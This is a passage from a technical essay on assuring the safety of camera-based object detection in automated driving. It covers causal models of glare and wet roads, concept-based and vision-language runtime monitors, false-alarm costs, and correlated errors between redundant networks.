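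P(miss | do(wet)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%.

Drying every road also gives 3%, so the water is harmless. Zou (2026) makes this distinction for visibility in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post for the University of York. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility is associated with a higher risk of collision, but a safety argument needs to establish how safety changes when visibility deteriorates.

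*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing safety assurance on models of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including conditions inside the system. The models combine causal links with probabilities and logical constraints that a computer can check, and the paper illustrates them with examples from automated driving. The researchers expect the models to help close the semantic gap, trace hazards to requirements and support monitoring on the road. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, are cautious about extensions to conventional assurance in general, and think that combining them may "go some way" to reducing the gaps.

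Vehicle safety research already includes causal analyses of driving scenarios. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds a causal model of reduced road friction and uses it to discuss what data to collect on the road and in simulation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) sort the conditions of a scenario by their role in the causal chain, so that engineers can refine their models step by step.

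Concept evidence could help build a causal model of this kind. Engineers know a good deal about how sun and water produce glare, but they cannot derive the function g from physics because it describes the behaviour of a trained network. They can estimate it with experiments that change one concept at a time. In the example with 200 scenes, drying the road would have prevented 55 of the 60 misses, so the wet road was a necessary part of the cause in about 92% of them. Wetting the road would have made the detector miss 55 of the 192 signs that it found on a dry road, or 29%. These percentages estimate what causal theory calls the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Calculating them this way requires the wet and dry outcomes for the same scene, which a simulator can provide but road testing cannot. Concept attribution can add causes that an expert on road conditions would overlook. If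 it shows that the detector relies on cones, then "cones present" should be an input to g.

The same data can show that the model is wrong. The two equations imply that a wet road affects detection only through glare, so among images with equal glare the miss rate should be the same on wet and dry roads. If the miss rate is 9% on wet roads and 3% on dry ones, the model lacks another link between wet roads and detection, perhaps because spray settles on the lens. This check needs only concept tags on test images, provided the tags are accurate and the groups are large enough.

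Zou warns that perception components, simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different interpretation of uncertainty or acceptable risk. A shared list of concepts might also address this problem. If "glare" has the same definition in all four, an engineer can at least tell whether a simulated test and a recorded failure concern the same condition.

A causal model still needs a complete list of causes, because engineers have to choose its variables. Before anyone knew about flickering LED signs, their effect would have been part of u₂, along with every other unlisted influence. Engineers can measure the combined effect of these influences. If the detector still misses 1% of signs when none of the listed causes is present, that 1% comes from outside the causal model. Some of those misses may come from conditions nobody has identified yet, and others may be network errors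 that follow no pattern a person could name.

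## Checking concepts while the vehicle drives

A car on the road meets conditions that its engineers never listed, and no one is there to label the correct answer in each image. A runtime monitor checks perception outputs as the car drives and flags those that may be wrong. A concept-based monitor does this by comparing detections with the concepts that should accompany them. A pedestrian usually has a visible head, torso or legs, so a "pedestrian" box with none of them is suspect, and so is a pair of legs without a box. Schwalbe notes that after an alarm the car can discard the output, correct it or query the network again. It can also slow down and ask the driver to take over. Such checks can miss dangerous errors, as with the roadwork sign that a concept bottleneck read as "yield" without breaking any rule.

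### A small classifier that checks each box

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that needs only the camera image and the detector's boxes. It cuts each box out of the image and scales it to a standard size. A filter turns this crop into a map of edges that depends little on colour and lighting. A small concept bottleneck model then predicts ten concepts from the map (head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people; wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars) and derives a class from them. If this class differs from the detector's, the monitor raises an alarm.

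The filter matters most in bad conditions. Keser and colleagues corrupted test images artificially and compared the bottleneck's accuracy with and without it:

| Test images | Persons, no filter | Persons, filter | Cars, no filter | Cars, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

Without the filter, accuracy on persons was between 33% and 35% for all nine kinds of corruption, so the model had probably stopped recognising people. But the filter discards colour, so a monitor that uses it cannot check whether a traffic sign has a red border.

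At first, the monitor missed most false detections. It flagged 4% of the false person boxes and 12% of the false car boxes that the detector YOLOv5 produced on COCO photographs. With the detector SqueezeDet on the driving dataset KITTI, it flagged 1% of the false pedestrian boxes and 7% of the false car boxes. Keser and colleagues then fine-tuned the monitor on SqueezeDet's boxes from about 3,700 KITTI images, with each box labelled as correct or false. After fine-tuning, it flagged 95% of the false pedestrian boxes and 56% of the false car boxes.

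The fine-tuning behind this gain weakens two of the design's advantages. The monitor learns one detector's mistakes, so a manufacturer may have to repeat the fine-tuning after retraining the detector. Keser and colleagues also do not report concept accuracy after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the value for "leg" still represents legs. Even with fine-tuning, some errors are hard to judge from a crop. If a box shows half a pedestrian, the box may be misplaced, or a parked car may be hiding the other half.

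### A fuzzy rule, from scores to an alarm

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached small concept models for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle to intermediate layers of two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet, without changing the detectors. Each concept model scores every pixel from 0 to 1. Their rule is that a pixel showing a body part must belong to a detected person.

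In ordinary logic, a pixel either obeys this rule or breaks it. Fuzzy logic allows truth values in between. In one common version,

a OR b = a + b − a·b

a → b = 1 − a + a·b,

where the arrow means "if a, then b". Suppose a pixel scores 0.7 for "leg" and 0.4 for "arm". The truth value of "body part" is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.82. The detector has only a weak person box there, with a confidence of 0.1. The truth value of the rule is then

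1 − 0.82 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.262.

The alarm value is 1 − 0.262, or about 0.74, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. If the box had a confidence of 0.9, the alarm value would be 0.08 and the pixel would raise no alarm.

Single pixels are noisy, so Schwalbe and colleagues average the alarm values over windows of 33 × 33 pixels and compare the highest average in the image with the threshold. This makes small people harder to catch. If a pedestrian 50 m away is 70 pixels tall and only one leg is visible, the leg might cover 35 × 10 pixels, about a third of a window. Even if the alarm value is 0.74 at each of those pixels, the average is only about 0.24. A threshold of 0.2 would catch this pedestrian but also raise more false alarms, for instance when the network confuses animals or puppets with people.

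On COCO photographs with EfficientDet, the monitor at one threshold caught at least 98% of the images in which the detector had missed a large enough area of a person, and about 60% of its alarms were right. Based on the reported scores, roughly 58% of the images contained such an error, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have done almost as well. At a stricter threshold, 95% of the alarms were right, but the monitor caught only about one in ten faulty images. Fuzzy values separated faulty from correct images slightly better than yes-or-no values did.

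Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, that a person box should contain a body part. It ranked false boxes well above correct ones, but because only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes were false, even the best threshold reached an F1 of only 0.25.

### Learning where the detector is reliable

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used concepts that describe the whole scene: weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. Their monitor learns from a record of the conditions in each image and whether the detector missed an object there. It groups similar conditions around typical examples, called prototypes, and learns one rule per group, of the form "if conditions resemble this prototype, the detector is unreliable". The degree of resemblance is

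μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²),

where d is the distance from the prototype and σ the spread of the group. At the prototype itself μ is 1, and at a distance of σ it is 0.5.

From 6,127 images in the driving dataset BDD100K, the monitor learned ten groups for a version of YOLOv5. Two predicted unreliable detection, one for dark city streets on clear nights and one for city streets on overcast days with a certain image quality. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the ODD and built a safety case for the remaining eight, for the hazard of a stopped car ahead. It multiplies three factors:

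If every miss leads to a crash, the estimated crash rate is 1.0 × 0.23 × 0.0022 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image, where 0.23 is the share of images with a miss and 0.0022 is the share of images with a stopped car.

At ten images a second, that is about one crash every three minutes. The bound is so high because the first factor is very cautious. In the system described, a crash would take 14 misses in a row. The chance of that would be 0.23¹⁴, about one in a billion, if misses in successive images were independent. They are not, and the safety case contains no estimate of how strongly they cluster. The argument shows where the evidence belongs in the safety case, but a maker would still have to supply that estimate, on which the result depends.

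Salvi and colleagues then tested the monitor on new images from within the restricted ODD. Each figure in the table is a share of all these images. "Dangerous" means missing a stopped car when that would lead to a collision.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses flagged | Dangerous misses not flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
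| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The first two columns should add up to the same total in every row but don't, so small differences mean little, though the large ones are clear. The neural network flagged most of the dangerous misses because it flagged most of the images. The fuzzy monitor rarely raised a false alarm, but it flagged none of the dangerous misses, of which there were only about 11. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without making the system less available, but the table supports only the claim about availability. They attribute the low safety gain to the ODD, which already excludes the worst conditions. But the detector still missed some object in about 40% of the remaining images, so the monitor had many misses left to flag.

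People supplied the weather, road and time labels in this experiment. A car would need another component to produce them, and that component would make its own errors.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a detector misses 0.3% of roadwork signs, and a monitor flags 90% of those misses but also 2% of the correct detections. In 100,000 encounters with roadwork signs, the monitor would raise 270 justified alarms and about 1,990 false ones. If each alarm prompted a request to take over, the driver would receive about seven unnecessary requests for every justified one, and might respond more slowly to the justified ones as a result.

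Braking on a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision, and deleting the suspect box can be worse. In the KITTI test, 28% of the pedestrian boxes that the fine-tuned monitor flagged were correct detections, so a car that deleted every flagged box would have ignored real pedestrians. Lowering the box's confidence or checking another sensor is safer.

A manufacturer can also have the vehicle wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. At ten images a second, five alarms take half a second, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 17 m.

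### Why independence decides the monitor's value

A safety case needs the rate of errors that nobody notices:

P(unnoticed miss) = P(miss) × P(no alarm | miss).

The second factor applies only to images on which the detector has already failed, which are not typical. Suppose two-thirds of the misses happen in low sun, and the monitor overlooks 10% of misses in other conditions. If it worked equally well in low sun, the unnoticed misses would be 0.03% of encounters. If glare also makes the monitor overlook every low-sun miss, those misses add up to 0.2% of encounters and the other unnoticed misses to 0.01%. The total is then 0.21%, seven times as many.

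For two networks with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both rates at 1%, independent networks fail together once in 10,000 cases. At ρ = 0.6, they fail together about 60 times as often. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured a correlation close to 0.6 between image classifiers with separate training data, architectures and starting weights. Training the networks to make different errors brought the correlation down to zero but made each network worse. Giving them different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more, though not enough to deliver the savings in test data that independence promises. These were small classifiers for handwritten characters and simple objects, so the figure for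 road scenes may differ.

The three concept monitors differ in what they share with the detector:

| Monitor | Training data | Camera | Detector's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keser and colleagues | Separate, until fine-tuning | Shared | Not used |
| Schwalbe and colleagues | Shared | Shared | Used |
| Salvi and colleagues | Includes the detector's errors | Shared for image quality | Not used |

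All three depend on the same camera, so dirt on the lens could defeat any of them along with the detector. Adding other sensors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines it across sensors, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

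### Objects without a box

A monitor that inspects bounding boxes cannot catch a pedestrian the detector misses, because there is no box to inspect. Keser and colleagues leave such misses to future work. The body-part rule can find some of them, but only if the detector's layers represent a leg even though it outputs no box for the pedestrian. If glare has removed the leg from those layers too, the rule cannot find the miss.

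Rules about the surroundings can also help find missed objects. For example, a row of cones and a narrowed lane without a roadwork sign would be suspicious. Earlier images can help too, because a pedestrian who was there in the last ten images has probably not vanished. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of missed objects in a sequence of a laser detector's activations. It did better than a matched monitor that used single frames.

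The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, instead of using named concepts. It rejects the image if the two disagree. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all COCO test images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. An alarm applies to the whole image and does not show where the problem is. Running both networks also adds a delay, which the researchers did not measure.

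The most direct remedy is a second sensor. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) uses a map of occupied space, built from redundant sensor data, to check for missed and falsely detected objects. Such a map could reveal an object of any kind where the camera detects an empty road, but it could not identify the object as a roadwork sign.

### Monitors that use vision-language models

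A concept check on a single bounding box would accept a traffic light carried as cargo on a lorry, because all its lamps are present. Vision-language models can judge the context around the object. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters detected 90.8% of unusual driving scenes, with an overall accuracy of 93.8%.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) tested the detection of semantic anomalies on 235 synthetic clips. A two-stage monitor missed 25 anomalies and raised 15 false alarms, while a single-stage check missed 51 and raised 9. The median response took 46.9 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 1.6 km.

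Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the response time of a seven-billion-parameter model from about 25 seconds to half a second on a single graphics card. They propose running it once or twice a second alongside the main driving system. However, compression needs care, because one four-bit version found only 10.6% of the anomalies in video.

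Using one model to check another can also fail. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether repeated answers from the open model LLaVA agreed about the objects in a street scene. The check rejected 305 of 310 wrong answers, but also 633 of 690 correct ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

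Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) came closer to a concept monitor in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. They used the image-and-text network CLIP to make 324 comparisons, such as whether a classifier's activations for a "truck" resembled "metallic" more than "ears". They report a detection accuracy of about 80%, but their results table gives the total share of misclassified images caught as 16.3%, even though the figure for every class is at least 50%. An assessor would have to ask how that total was calculated. The classifier sorted everyday photographs, and the test included only about 40 misclassified ones.

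All these results come from recorded or generated images. Nobody appears to have published how often a concept-based or vision-language monitor raises justified and false alarms in vehicles on the road. A manufacturer could collect this data by running the monitor silently in its fleet, logging alarms without letting them affect the driving. The log would give the false-alarm rate and supply images for the field monitoring that ISO 21448 already requires. It would miss cases where the detector and the monitor failed together, unless a person also reviewed a random sample of drives.
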